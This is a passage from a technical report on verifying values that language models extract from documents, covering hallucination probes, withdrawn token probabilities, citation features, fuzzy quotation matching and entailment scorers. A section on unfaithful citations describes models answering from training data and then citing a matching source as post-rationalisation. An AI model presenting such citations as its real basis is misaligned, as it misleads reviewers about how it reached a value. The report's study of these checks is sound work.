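A more recent approach trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to recognise hallucination from the hidden states. Salehmohamed and colleagues had LLaMA-2 7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage did not answer, which resemble fields that a document leaves blank. Another model, Mistral 7B, labelled each answer as supported by the passage or not, and the probes learned to predict these labels. On 5,000 held-out answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.858 and matched Mistral's labels 80% of the time.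 Even a simple probe that averaged all the vectors into one reached an AUROC of 0.744. Running a probe took between 1 and 7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took more than four seconds.

These scores are better than those attention achieved, though on a different task. But Mistral's verdicts were based on the text alone, so the experiment shows that hidden states can approximate a text-based check with little compute. It cannot show that they catch errors such a check would miss. Salehmohamed and colleagues also compared the probes with simple measures of text similarity, whose AUROC was at most 0.42. This is below chance, which suggests that those measures ranked examples in the wrong order, so the probes' large lead over them means little.

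Each probe is also specific to one model. Hidden states differ between models, so a probe trained on LLaMA-2 may be useless on its successor until someone collects answers from the new model and retrains the probe.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

None of the three companies returns attention weights or hidden states for its hosted models. They do offer citation features, but these return passages of text. Access to token probabilities has varied more, and has mostly shrunk:

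| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not available unless reasoning is off |
| Gemini 3 series | No longer returned |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Request ignored, field always empty |

The OpenAI rows are based on *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide for developers, which says to remove logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning (text that a model generates for itself before it answers). Astra and 6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so the instruction applies to every request to them.

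Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get logprobs for extraction. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for plain text but an empty list when the request included a JSON schema. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. Developers in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, could get the probability of the token the model chose, but several models returned a server error when developers requested two or more alternatives. Without the alternatives, a user can see that "17" had a probability of 0.6 but not whether "11" had the other 0.4.

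Google introduced logprobs on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". In 2026, a developer asked in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* why requests that had worked the day before now failed. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug, since the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone replied that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The forum does not show whether that person worked for Google, but Google also removed the section on logprobs from its official documentation, *Content generation parameters*, between December 2025 and July 2026.

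Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. The interface accepts a request for logprobs without an error but returns none. A program that doesn't check for them could therefore treat every value as having passed a confidence check that never ran, so a missing score should always count as a failure. Repeating a request and comparing the answers can partly replace the missing probabilities, although some newer models no longer let users adjust how much their answers vary.

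### Why providers withhold them

OpenAI's guide and Google's documentation give no reason for these limits. One likely motive is to make the models harder to copy. Token probabilities reveal much more about a model than its text does, and a competitor could use them to train an imitation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by combining logprobs with another setting. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

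Reasoning provides another motive. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one participant notes that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered logprobs since the first, o1-preview. Providers generally keep the full reasoning text private, and its token probabilities would reveal a good deal of it. They could return probabilities for the final answer alone, but these would be less informative than they look. If R is the reasoning text, each factor becomes

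$$p(y_i \mid X, P, R, y_{<i})$$

Suppose the model first infers, in reasoning the user can't see, that a hearing in Toronto in 2012 must have been in person. By the time it fills in the field, "in person" may have a probability of 0.99, even though the inference was doubtful.

Size is also a problem for attention weights and hidden states. In the experiment by Salehmohamed and colleagues, even a small model's hidden states took about 25 megabytes for one answer of up to 96 tokens.

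### Whether reliable grounding needs internal access

The argument for internal access starts from the fact that the text cited to support a value may not be where the value came from. A model may write "in person" by default, then cite "Heard at Toronto" when asked for evidence. The output would look the same if the model had derived the value from that phrase, so only the model's internal computation could show which happened.

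Models' own citations are also a poor substitute, at least for small models. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, they matched the reference exactly less than 3% of the time, compared with 58% to 92% for attention on text-only inputs. Text-based checkers make mistakes too, and the best F1 score in the study by Peisakhovsky and colleagues was 0.67. If a model overlooks the decision date and writes null, a checker has no passage to compare it with, but a probability of only 0.55 for the null would be a good reason to look again. None of the experiments above tested this use of probabilities, though it may be the most valuable one.

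The argument for checking outputs is that support is a relationship between two texts, so "17 January 2012" supports 2012-01-17 even if the model reached the date by luck. If a party to the case disputes the date, the person responsible for the record can show them the source sentence, but an attention score of 0.021 would not persuade them. A text check also keeps working when the provider replaces the model, whereas an internal score needs a new threshold or a new probe.

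The experiments support this view. Yan et al. and Salehmohamed et al. both used a model that read the text to decide which outputs were hallucinated. If that judgement is good enough to test the internal signals, it should also be good enough to check the values directly. An internal signal could still need less compute or time, but text similarity, which also needs little compute, did at least as well as attention.

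For someone who has to show that a document supports each value, I think the second argument is stronger. The F1 of 0.67 came from a harder task, finding every inconsistency in a whole summary, whereas a checker for one field only has to compare a single value with a passage that is usually short. Internal access would help most with deciding which values and empty fields a person should check first. It would matter more if the user had to prove that the model didn't rely on outside knowledge, but attention and hidden states can't prove that yet either.

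### Running an open-weight model

A user who wants the internal signals can get all of them by running an open-weight model on their own machines. This also keeps the documents in-house and prevents a provider from changing the model without warning. But the user has to supply the hardware and expertise, and may have to accept lower accuracy.

The study by Vargas and colleagues gives an idea of the resources needed, although its models are now old. They had two graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so they stored each parameter in 8 bits, which halves that. They fine-tuned the model on rulings that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled, after people had corrected the labels.

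Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2 70B's accuracy from 61.7% to 79.4%, while the hosted GPT-4 Turbo reached 86.1% without fine-tuning. The real gap may have been smaller, because GPT-4 Turbo had also drafted the labels, and any of its mistakes that the reviewers missed would count in its favour. The newer LLaMA-3 8B scored 76.6% with no fine-tuning and about a ninth of the parameters, so the hardware requirement was already falling quickly. The fine-tuned models hallucinated fewer values, but they were also more cautious, and Vargas and colleagues warn that they left out a substantial part of the usable information.

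Internal signals also don't stop a model from inventing values. In Usman's experiments with the social media posts, the open-weight models invented answers in most trials, even when the schema let them decline. Switching from a hosted model that leaves blank fields empty to a local one that fills them in wouldn't be worthwhile, even if the local model had a probe that caught some of the errors.

A user can combine the two by having the hosted model extract the values and a small local model compute how probable each value is with and without the document, using the contrast described earlier. The local model can score values it didn't produce. On the tribunal decision, this might flag "in person", because the text makes that value only slightly more likely. It would probably miss "J. Burrow", and the scores would reflect the local model's probabilities, not why the hosted model produced a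 value. The user would still need a set of documents with known answers to find out which scores deserve attention.

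## Asking for a quotation and finding it in the document

A user who can't see inside a hosted model can still ask it to return evidence with each value. For the decision date, the schema can include a second field for the place in the document that supports 2012-02-03. Ordinary code can then check that this place exists. The strength of the check depends on the form of the evidence and on how strictly the code compares it with the document.

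### Four ways to point to a passage

| Method | Evidence for the decision date | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character positions | 46 to 61 | The model miscounts |
| Copied quotation | "Decision 3 February 2012" | The model changes the wording |
| Number of a pre-numbered passage | 2 | The model gives the wrong number |
| Provider's citation feature | A pointer that the provider turns into the sentence | The model cites the wrong sentence or none |

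Character positions are compact but unreliable. A language model receives text as tokens, not letters, and learns only indirectly how many characters each token contains. To work out that "3 February 2012" begins at character 46 (counting from 0), it would have to add up the lengths of all the tokens before it. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, call the resulting positions "informed guesses". They compared several ways for open-weight models to mark parts of a text, scoring how well the marked characters overlapped with the right ones. On finding names, Llama 3.3 70B scored 28 out of 100 when it gave character positions, 70 when the input had a position printed before each word, and 82 when it copied out the names. A miscount of even one character can corrupt an extracted value. In the tribunal decision, positions 45 to 60 give "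 3 February 201", which is missing the last digit of the year.

A copied quotation avoids counting, but the same words may appear more than once. "2012" occurs twice in the decision, so quoting it alone doesn't show which occurrence is the source. Semin and colleagues built an artificial test full of repeated words and had the models state which occurrence they were quoting. This raised Llama's score from 49 to 87, but it requires counting again. In most documents it is simpler to ask for a longer quotation, such as "Decision 3 February 2012", which occurs only once.

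To use passage numbers, code splits the document and numbers the pieces before sending it:

```
[1] Heard at Toronto on 17 January 2012.
[2] Decision 3 February 2012.
[3] Panel member A. Moreau.
[4] Counsel for the claimant J. Burrow.
```

The model returns the sentence number 2 as its evidence for the decision date, and the code looks up that sentence in its own copy of the document. The model never writes the sentence, so it cannot misquote it. *Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of this idea, which Matt Yeung called "deterministic quoting", where code copies the quotations from the source.

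The model can still give the wrong passage number. Code can reject a number that matches no passage, or the schema can list the valid numbers so that constrained decoding produces only those. A valid but wrong number is harder to notice, because the code then displays a real sentence. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 67 veterinary questions from journal articles and gave a copied excerpt, a source ID and line numbers for each claim. At most 2% of the citations had a source ID that didn't exist. Wrong line numbers were more common for some models. About 8% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts were exact copies from the right article but not from the lines it cited, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.4.

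If the model is asked for both a number and a quotation, the code can detect this error by checking whether the quotation appears in the numbered passage. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends using blocks such as paragraphs as the passages in most systems, because line ranges are harder for models. Larger blocks give the reviewer more to read, however. Sentences work well for a document as short as the tribunal decision.

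### Anthropic's citation feature

Anthropic offers passage numbering as part of its interface. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to the feature, it works as follows:

1. The user attaches the documents and turns citations on for all of them.
2. Anthropic's software extracts the text, if the document is a PDF, and splits it into sentences. Users who want other units can supply their own pieces, which the software leaves whole.
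3. Claude writes its answer and includes pointers to sentences in an internal format.
4. The software replaces each pointer with the text of the cited sentences and their location. The location is a range of characters for plain text, a range of pages for PDFs, or a range of piece numbers for the user's own pieces.

For the decision date, the citation would contain "Decision 3 February 2012." and character positions 37 to 63, which include the space after the full stop. The positions are reliable because software computed them, and the user doesn't pay for the quoted text as output.

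The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The November version leaves out this guarantee but describes the same mechanism. A valid pointer only means that the cited sentence exists, so the pointer would still be valid if Claude attached the sentence about Moreau to the decision date.

The feature has several limits that matter for extraction:

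- It cannot cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text. The user has to run OCR first and send the result as text, and the citations then point to the OCR text, including its errors.
- It cannot cite less than a sentence, as Anthropic's *Citations* tutorial explains. This works for prose, but a form or table may have no sentences, so the user would do better to supply each row as a separate piece.
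- Claude can read a document's title and any background notes that the user adds, but it cannot cite them. If the file name contains the decision date, Claude could take the date from there and have nothing to cite.
- It works poorly with JSON. In May, a request that combined citations with a strict schema returned an error. The November guide doesn't mention the error, but Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations.

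Anthropic instead recommends asking for one line per field, such as "decision_date: 2012-02-03", and turning the lines into a record with ordinary code. This loses the benefits of constrained decoding, so the code also has to check that date fields contain dates and that the hearing type is on the list.

Even this method does not guarantee a value or a citation for every field, and Anthropic tells developers to check for both. For the tribunal decision, the code should expect citations for the two dates and the panel member but none for the hearing type or interpreter. A hearing type of "in person" without a citation should go straight to a reviewer.

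Anthropic reported at launch that, in its internal tests, the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built systems. The gap may be different now that models copy text more accurately.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI's file search tool adds citations to a model's answers, but they give much less detail. A developer's example in the forum thread *GPT-5 not quoting excerpts with quotation marks in the Response API* contains a file ID, a file name and a number called an index, but no quoted passage. The index marks where the citation belongs in the answer, not a position in the file, according to an OpenAI engineer's reply to axelrothing in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*. For extraction from a single document, such a citation adds nothing, because the user already knows which file the value should come from. In 2026, developers also complained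 in *File Citations bug in file_search citations using gpt-5.5* that answers contained raw citation markers while the list of citations was empty.

For anything more precise, OpenAI explains how developers can build their own system by labeling each block with an ID, specifying the exact marker the model should write, and extracting the markers from the answer. OpenAI's code for the last step only checks that an ID has the right form, so the developer still has to check that the prompt contained it. For extraction, putting the passage number in an ordinary schema field is easier, works with strict schemas, and doesn't depend on any provider's citation feature.

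LangExtract is an open-source Python library from Google that works with Gemini and other models. According to Google's *Introducing LangExtract*, it maps every extracted item to its exact character positions in the source. The model copies out the text and the library searches for it, so the model doesn't have to count characters.

Some extracted items have no match in the document. LangExtract prompts usually include a few worked examples, and according to the library's documentation, models sometimes extract from those examples instead of the document. If an example decision named B. Tremblay as the panel member, that name might appear in the record for Moreau's decision. LangExtract would find no match for the name and leave its position empty, and the user can filter out such items.

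LangExtract locates only the copied text, not the attributes that a model can attach to it. *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a version of LangExtract for the programming language Elixir, labels these attributes "untrusted". If the model copies "3 February 2012" correctly but attaches the normalised date 2012-02-13, the library reports an exact match even though the date in the record is wrong.

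### How often models miscopy

In SafePassage, Barrow and colleagues had nine models extract values from Canadian refugee decisions and copy a short piece of the document as evidence for each value. The copied text was usually the value itself and one or two neighbouring words. Even for the best models, an exact search failed to find 5–10% of these quotations. OpenAI's o4-mini miscopied the evidence for about 5% of its values, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 42%.

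Many of the changes were corrections. A model wrote "October 2007" where a scan had produced "o ctober 2007". Another turned "(in chamb ers)" into "(in chambres)", which removed the gap but changed the English word to French. These changes are mostly harmless. A third document listed "february 2, 2012 july 24, 2012" after the French words for hearing dates, and the model's quotation left out the February date. The quotation still supported 24 July as a hearing date, but a reader who saw only the quotation wouldn't know about the earlier one.

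The SafePassage models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models now copy more accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told the models to support every claim with an exact quotation. For seven of these models, the table shows how many quotations matched the cited section. The last column also counts quotations that differ only in formatting or in omissions marked with an ellipsis.

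| Model | Exact match (%) | With small differences allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 |

These guidelines were clean digital text, so scanned documents may produce more mismatches. The prompt and the type of answer also affect how often excerpts match. In the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues, 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts were exact, or 95% when they allowed ellipses. Across the six models, exact matches ranged from 42% for Mistral Small 4 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

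Kartáč and colleagues also had a model sort the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. It was right in 89 of the 100 cases they checked. For five of the six models, at most 2% of all excerpts were fabricated, although up to 29% had failed the exact match. For Mistral Small 4, about 14% were fabricated. With a good model, a failed exact match usually means the model reformatted or reworded a real passage, so a system that rejects every such value will discard many correct ones.

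A quotation can also combine real text from different places. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a study of searching transcripts, GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, but in one failure it joined pieces of the passage that weren't next to each other. Doing the same to the tribunal decision could produce "Panel member J. Burrow", which is false even though all its words appear in the document in the same order.

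Constrained decoding can prevent an open-weight model from miscopying quotations. LogitMatch, a method developed by Semin and colleagues, requires the first token of a quotation to come from the document and each later token to continue the text from that point or end the quotation. Llama shortened "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens" without this restriction but kept the spaces with it. The method has to change token probabilities during generation, so it doesn't work with hosted models. It also can't stop the model from choosing the wrong passage.

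### Searching for an imperfect copy

With a hosted model, the user's code has to decide whether an imperfect quotation is close enough to the document's text. The code first searches for the exact quotation, and if it finds a match, it doesn't need to do anything more.

If the search for the quotation fails, the code can clean up both texts and search again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues convert everything to lower case, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduce repeated spaces to one, and remove list bullets, table markup and the guidelines' reference numbers. This recovered 24% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations but fewer than 8% for most models. The code should record the original positions so that it can show the reviewer the unaltered passage. It should not remove anything that can change a value, such as a minus sign, a decimal point or the "~" before an approximate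 number.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its parts appear in the document in the right order. They ignore parts shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. This is reasonable for long guidelines but risky for extraction, since it would accept "Panel member ... claimant J. Burrow". Asking the model for one unbroken passage is safer.

Clean-up can't repair a changed letter or a missing word. Barrow and colleagues therefore use Smith–Waterman alignment, a method from molecular biology for finding similar stretches in two sequences. It compares the quotation c with the document d, one character at a time:

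1. Make a table with a row for each character of the quotation and a column for each character of the document.
2. Fill each cell with the best score of any alignment that ends there. In a simple version, a match earns one point, while a mismatch or a gap (a character with no partner in the other text) costs one point:

$$H_{i,j} = \max\{0,\; H_{i-1,j-1} + \sigma(c_i, d_j),\; H_{i-1,j} - 1,\; H_{i,j-1} - 1\}$$

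Here σ is 1 if the two characters match and −1 if they differ. The first row and column of the table start at zero.

3. Find the highest score in the table and trace the alignment back from there until the score reaches zero.

The zero in the formula lets the alignment restart at any point, so the method can find a short passage inside a long document. It also lets the alignment leave out the beginning or end of the quotation. For a 50-character quotation and a 200,000-character document, the table has 10 million cells, which a modern computer can fill in a fraction of a second.

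Barrow and colleagues then divide the number of matching characters, M, by the length of the alignment, L, which includes mismatches and gaps:

$$s = \frac{M}{L}$$

In their example, 31 of 35 aligned characters match, so the score is 0.886. They reject a value if its quotation scores below 0.6. They chose a low threshold to avoid discarding quotations that the model had miscopied, at the risk of accepting some invented ones.

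### Where the alignment score fails

A high score doesn't guarantee that the important characters match. Suppose the model returns the wrong decision date, 2012-02-13, and quotes "Decision 13 February 2012" as evidence. The quotation differs from the document only by the extra 1. The alignment has 24 matches and one gap, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96, well above the threshold.

The formula also leaves out any part of the quotation outside the alignment. Suppose the model invents the sentence "An interpreter assisted the claimant". The best match in the decision is " the claimant", including the space before it. All 13 characters match, so the score is 13/13.

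Barrow and colleagues do not discuss these cases. The calculations in the following table and the stricter rules after it are this report's own analysis, not part of SafePassage. The table uses the simple scoring above, and its last column divides the number of matches by the length of the quotation or the alignment, whichever is longer.

| Quotation | Matched text in the decision | SafePassage score | Stricter score |
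|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 3 February 2012 | The same words | 24/24 = 1.00 | 24/24 = 1.00 |
| Decision 13 February 2012 | Decision 3 February 2012 | 24/25 = 0.96 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Panel member J. Burrow | Panel member A. | 15/16 = 0.94 | 15/22 = 0.68 |
| An interpreter assisted the claimant | the claimant | 13/13 = 1.00 | 13/36 = 0.36 |

Dividing by the length of the quotation is enough to reject the invented interpreter, but it wouldn't penalise words that the model left out. If a document contained "The claim is not accepted" and the model quoted "The claim is accepted", all 21 characters of the quotation would match, giving a score of 1.00. Dividing by the greater of the two lengths lowers the score to 21/25 = 0.84, which is still high for a quotation with the opposite meaning.

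No threshold on its own can solve this, because one character can change a date and three can reverse a sentence. The code therefore needs some exact rules as well:

- Every number in the quotation must appear in the matched passage, digit for digit and in the same order. "13" then fails against "3".
- Every name in the quotation must appear in the matched passage. "Burrow" then fails, because the alignment stops before any surname.
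- Reviewers and any later checks must use the document's own words, not the model's version. This exposes a missing "not".

These rules will reject some good quotations. If a scan contains "2O12" with a letter O and the model correctly writes "2012", the quotation fails the number rule. A person should check such cases, since the same mismatch could come from a model changing a correct digit. The amount of checking depends mainly on the model. For 1,000 decisions with three quotations each, a 5% failure rate means 150 quotations to check and a 0.5% rate means 15. With a model that copies as accurately as Claude Opus 5 did, the user could skip fuzzy matching on clean text and send every mismatch to a reviewer.

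SafePassage has some protection against these errors because, after alignment, a second model called a support scorer judges whether the matched text from the document supports the value. For the wrong date, the scorer would compare 2012-02-13 with "Decision 3 February 2012" and could reject the value. For the invented interpreter, it would have only "the claimant" as evidence. This protection is lost if a developer treats the alignment score as the final check. It is also lost if the scorer reads the model's quotation instead of the matched text, because "Decision 13 February 2012" supports the wrong date.

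The paper describes no minimum length for the matched text and no rule for how much of the quotation has to match. The code may contain a safeguard that the paper leaves out, but it doesn't appear to be public. The paper also doesn't give the penalties for mismatches and gaps, which matter too. In its example with the missing February date, the matched passage includes both dates, which suggests that long gaps are penalized only lightly. The quotation has 35 characters and the passage has 52, so the score is 35/52 = 0.67, just enough to pass. If gaps carried no penalty, the invented interpreter would probably fail, because its best alignment would match letters scattered across the decision and become very long. Anyone who builds a similar check should test it on invented quotations before choosing a threshold.

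### What a located quotation leaves open

A real quotation may not contain all the evidence for a claim. In the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one real quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. The missing evidence was usually in the text the model had read. When another model searched the same sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85%. The claims were long sentences with several details, so the problem should be smaller for single values.

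A quotation as short as the ones in SafePassage may not support the extracted value, even if it appears in the document. "A. Moreau" shows that the name is in the decision, but not that Moreau was the panel member. The prompt should therefore require a whole sentence, or at least the words that show what the value means. In the same study, telling models that their quotations had to support every point of the claim improved results for most of them.

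The model may also have reached the value without using the passage it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited text supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that text. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a matching source. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

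A citation can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model might take the decision date from its training data and then cite sentence 2, which gives the same date.

Asking for the quotation before the value may make post-rationalisation less likely, for the same reason that a status field should come first. SafePassage's sample schema puts the value first, and none of these studies compared the two orders. Neither order guarantees faithfulness, because a reasoning model may settle on a value before it writes either field.

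Software that adds citations after the model has finished has a similar problem. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested a method that cites the passage most similar to the finished answer, which was not always the most faithful evidence. The same paper also tested moving each of the model's own citations to the closest matching passage. On two sets of questions, this raised the F1 score for finding the right passage from 6 to 24 for a Qwen model, but lowered it from 29 to 21 for a Gemma model.

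A correct citation is still enough to show that the document supports a date. If the model memorized an earlier version of the decision and gives a date that the tribunal has since corrected, comparing that date with the cited sentence will reveal the error. Unfaithful citations are more dangerous where the evidence is open to interpretation, as with "Heard at Toronto", because a reviewer may assume that the model weighed the words and found them sufficient. The reviewer should judge the passage against the field's definition, without treating the model's choice of passage as evidence.

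## Checking that the quotation supports the value

A quotation can match the document exactly and still not support the extracted value. For example, one model quoted "date(s) of hearing" as evidence of a private hearing. In another case from Barrow and colleagues, a model gave a location as Ontario and quoted a fragment of a minister's title. Both quotations were in the decisions, so searching for them could not expose the errors.

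Simple rules catch some of these cases. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes a system that extracts settings from satellite test records and requires a quotation for each value. In two versions of the records, a model wrongly returned 65 g (a level of acceleration) as the threshold for aborting a test. The first check accepted this value because the quotation was real and contained "65 g". A second rule, written for that field, rejected it because the quotation had no wording about aborting. The checks turned the remaining plausible errors into empty fields but lowered recall somewhat. Each field needs its own rule, however, so researchers have also looked for checkers that work on any field.

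### Treating support as entailment

Barrow and colleagues use natural language inference, a standard task in language research that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. It contradicts the hypothesis if they can't both be true, and is neutral otherwise. In SafePassage, the premise is the passage that the alignment step found in the document, and the hypothesis is the field name followed by the value.

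For the tribunal decision, a good scorer would give these answers:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 3 February 2012 | Decision date: 2012-02-03 | Entails |
| Decision 3 February 2012 | Decision date: 2012-02-13 | Contradicts |
| Counsel for the claimant J. Burrow | Panel member: J. Burrow | Contradicts |
| Panel member A. Moreau | Panel member: Anne Moreau | Neutral |
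| Heard at Toronto | Hearing type: in person | Neutral, unless the field's definition settles it |

Only entailment counts as support, so it makes no difference here whether the scorer calls a bad value neutral or contradicted.

The scorer is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. For each pair it computes three raw scores, one for each relation, and converts them to probabilities. The support score is the probability of entailment:

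$$s = p(\text{entails} \mid \hat{c}, h) = \frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_n} + e^{z_c}}$$

Here ĉ is the passage, h is the hypothesis, and the three z terms are the raw scores for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. For example, if the raw scores are 3, 1 and −1, s is 0.87. The user rejects any extracted value whose s is below a chosen threshold.

The user gets this probability by running the scorer on the passage and the value alone, so the method works with any extraction model and doesn't need the token probabilities that providers withhold.

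A hypothesis such as "Hearing type: in person" leaves out the field's definition. If the user has decided that "heard at [city]" means in person, DeBERTa cannot apply that rule unless it has learned it from labelled examples or the user adds the rule to the premise.

### Using a language model as grader

The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the passage supports the value. Barrow and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Their prompt included the case of the claimant listed as a judge and two solved examples: a date written as "jun 14, 25", which supports 2025-06-14, and a hearing type with no passage at all. A verdict of "supports" counts as 1 and "insufficient" as 0.

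A grader needs no training for a new field, and its prompt can include the field's definition. But it is slower and more expensive than a small scorer, and its scores are no more fine-grained for ranking doubtful values.

Even a highly capable grader has to see the source document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three graders 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the source document, the graders scored between 0.57 and 0.59; with it, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80. These ranges include the scores of the most capable grader, Claude Opus 4.8, which was 10 to 17 times the price of the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

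Those claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a common benchmark for support checkers that may be easier than checking extracted values. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed about 24,000 reasoning traces for the benchmark's claims and found that verifying them mostly meant locating matching text. It depended much less on noticing that evidence was absent, which a checker for the tribunal's hearing type has to do.

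### The SafePassage results

Barrow and colleagues took 1,000 refugee decisions from the AsyLex collection. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to extract seven kinds of value, including dates, judges, organisations and hearing types. People then labelled 1,500 of the extracted values, and the researchers used up to 500 of these labels to train their own scorers.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged values that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated values that the scorer flagged.

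| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then on human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 as grader | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTa trained on human labels only | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| DeBERTa trained on GPT-4.1's labels only | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTa entailment model without further training | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |

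Without further training, the entailment model missed about four in five hallucinated values, and two-thirds of its warnings were false. Kumar and colleagues got similarly poor results with another DeBERTa model on AI-written answers. Its median entailment score was 0.995 for correct claims and 0.986 for claims containing a hallucination, so it is hard to set a threshold that separates them.

One likely reason is the kind of examples such models learn from. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained DeBERTa to recognise when evidence doesn't settle a scientific claim, then tested it on 54 on-topic passages that didn't settle the claim. A version trained on empty placeholders recognised none of the 54, although it was perfect on other placeholders. Training on unrelated passages raised the share to 22%, and training on near misses raised it to 69%.

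SafePassage's training labels came from real extraction output, so they probably included near misses such as "date(s) of hearing" for "private". Training examples for a scorer of the tribunal records should include cases like Burrow as panel member, not only values with a blank or irrelevant quotation.

The training took little human work. Annotators labelled about 250 values an hour, so 500 labels took about two hours. A scorer first trained on GPT-4.1's labels needed only 200 human labels, or less than an hour's work, to outperform GPT-4.1.

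The small scorer was also much cheaper to run. It checked 250 values per second on a graphics processor rented at $0.59 an hour, which comes to less than $0.0000007 per value. The GPT-4.1 grader cost about $0.002 per value. Barrow and colleagues report a difference of roughly 2,000 times, but at these prices it is about 3,000 times.

Neither ratio includes the cost of training. The best scorer was trained on about 40,000 GPT-4.1 labels, which would cost about $80 at the same price per label. The scorer would have to check about 40,000 values to save that much, or about 4,400 decisions with nine values each. For a single batch of a few hundred decisions, a hosted grader is cheaper and simpler.

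### What the 85% figure covers

Barrow and four colleagues state that SafePassage "reduces hallucinations by up to 85%". This figure is the best scorer's recall (0.857) on one collection of legal documents, with the same fields in training and testing. All five work for Pattern Data, a company in this business, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the result.

The test was also fairly small. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the results for all four versions of DeBERTa are consistent with a test set containing 105 hallucinated values. If so, the best scorer caught 90 of them and raised seven false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 0.78 to 0.91, so its lead over GPT-4.1's 0.782 could be partly due to chance.

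The annotators judged test cases that each consisted of the field, the value and the supporting passage, not the whole decision, so a value that the passage supports but a later paragraph corrects would probably count as safe. The 85% measures agreement about passages, which is easier to achieve than a correct record.

The scorer can't detect omissions, because it only checks values that the model returned. Deleting every value the scorer flags can even add omissions, since each false alarm removes a correct value. Flagged values can also be correct but badly quoted, like "Canada" with "refugee protection division" as its evidence, and a second search of the document may find better support for them. Sending flagged values to a reviewer, or at least keeping them in a log, is safer than deleting them.

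How much a scorer helps also depends on the extraction model. The best model, o4-mini, gave adequate evidence for about 95% of its values before any filtering. With nine values per decision, that left about one unsupported value in every two decisions.

### What a short passage hides

Because SafePassage's quotations are short, its scorer could judge only a few words at a time. Suppose a longer version of the tribunal decision ended with "Correction: the decision date should read 6 February 2012." The passage "Decision 3 February 2012" would still entail 2012-02-03, so even a perfect scorer would accept the wrong date. It would make the same mistake if a model quoted counsel's statement that an interpreter attended, but the next sentence said that none did.

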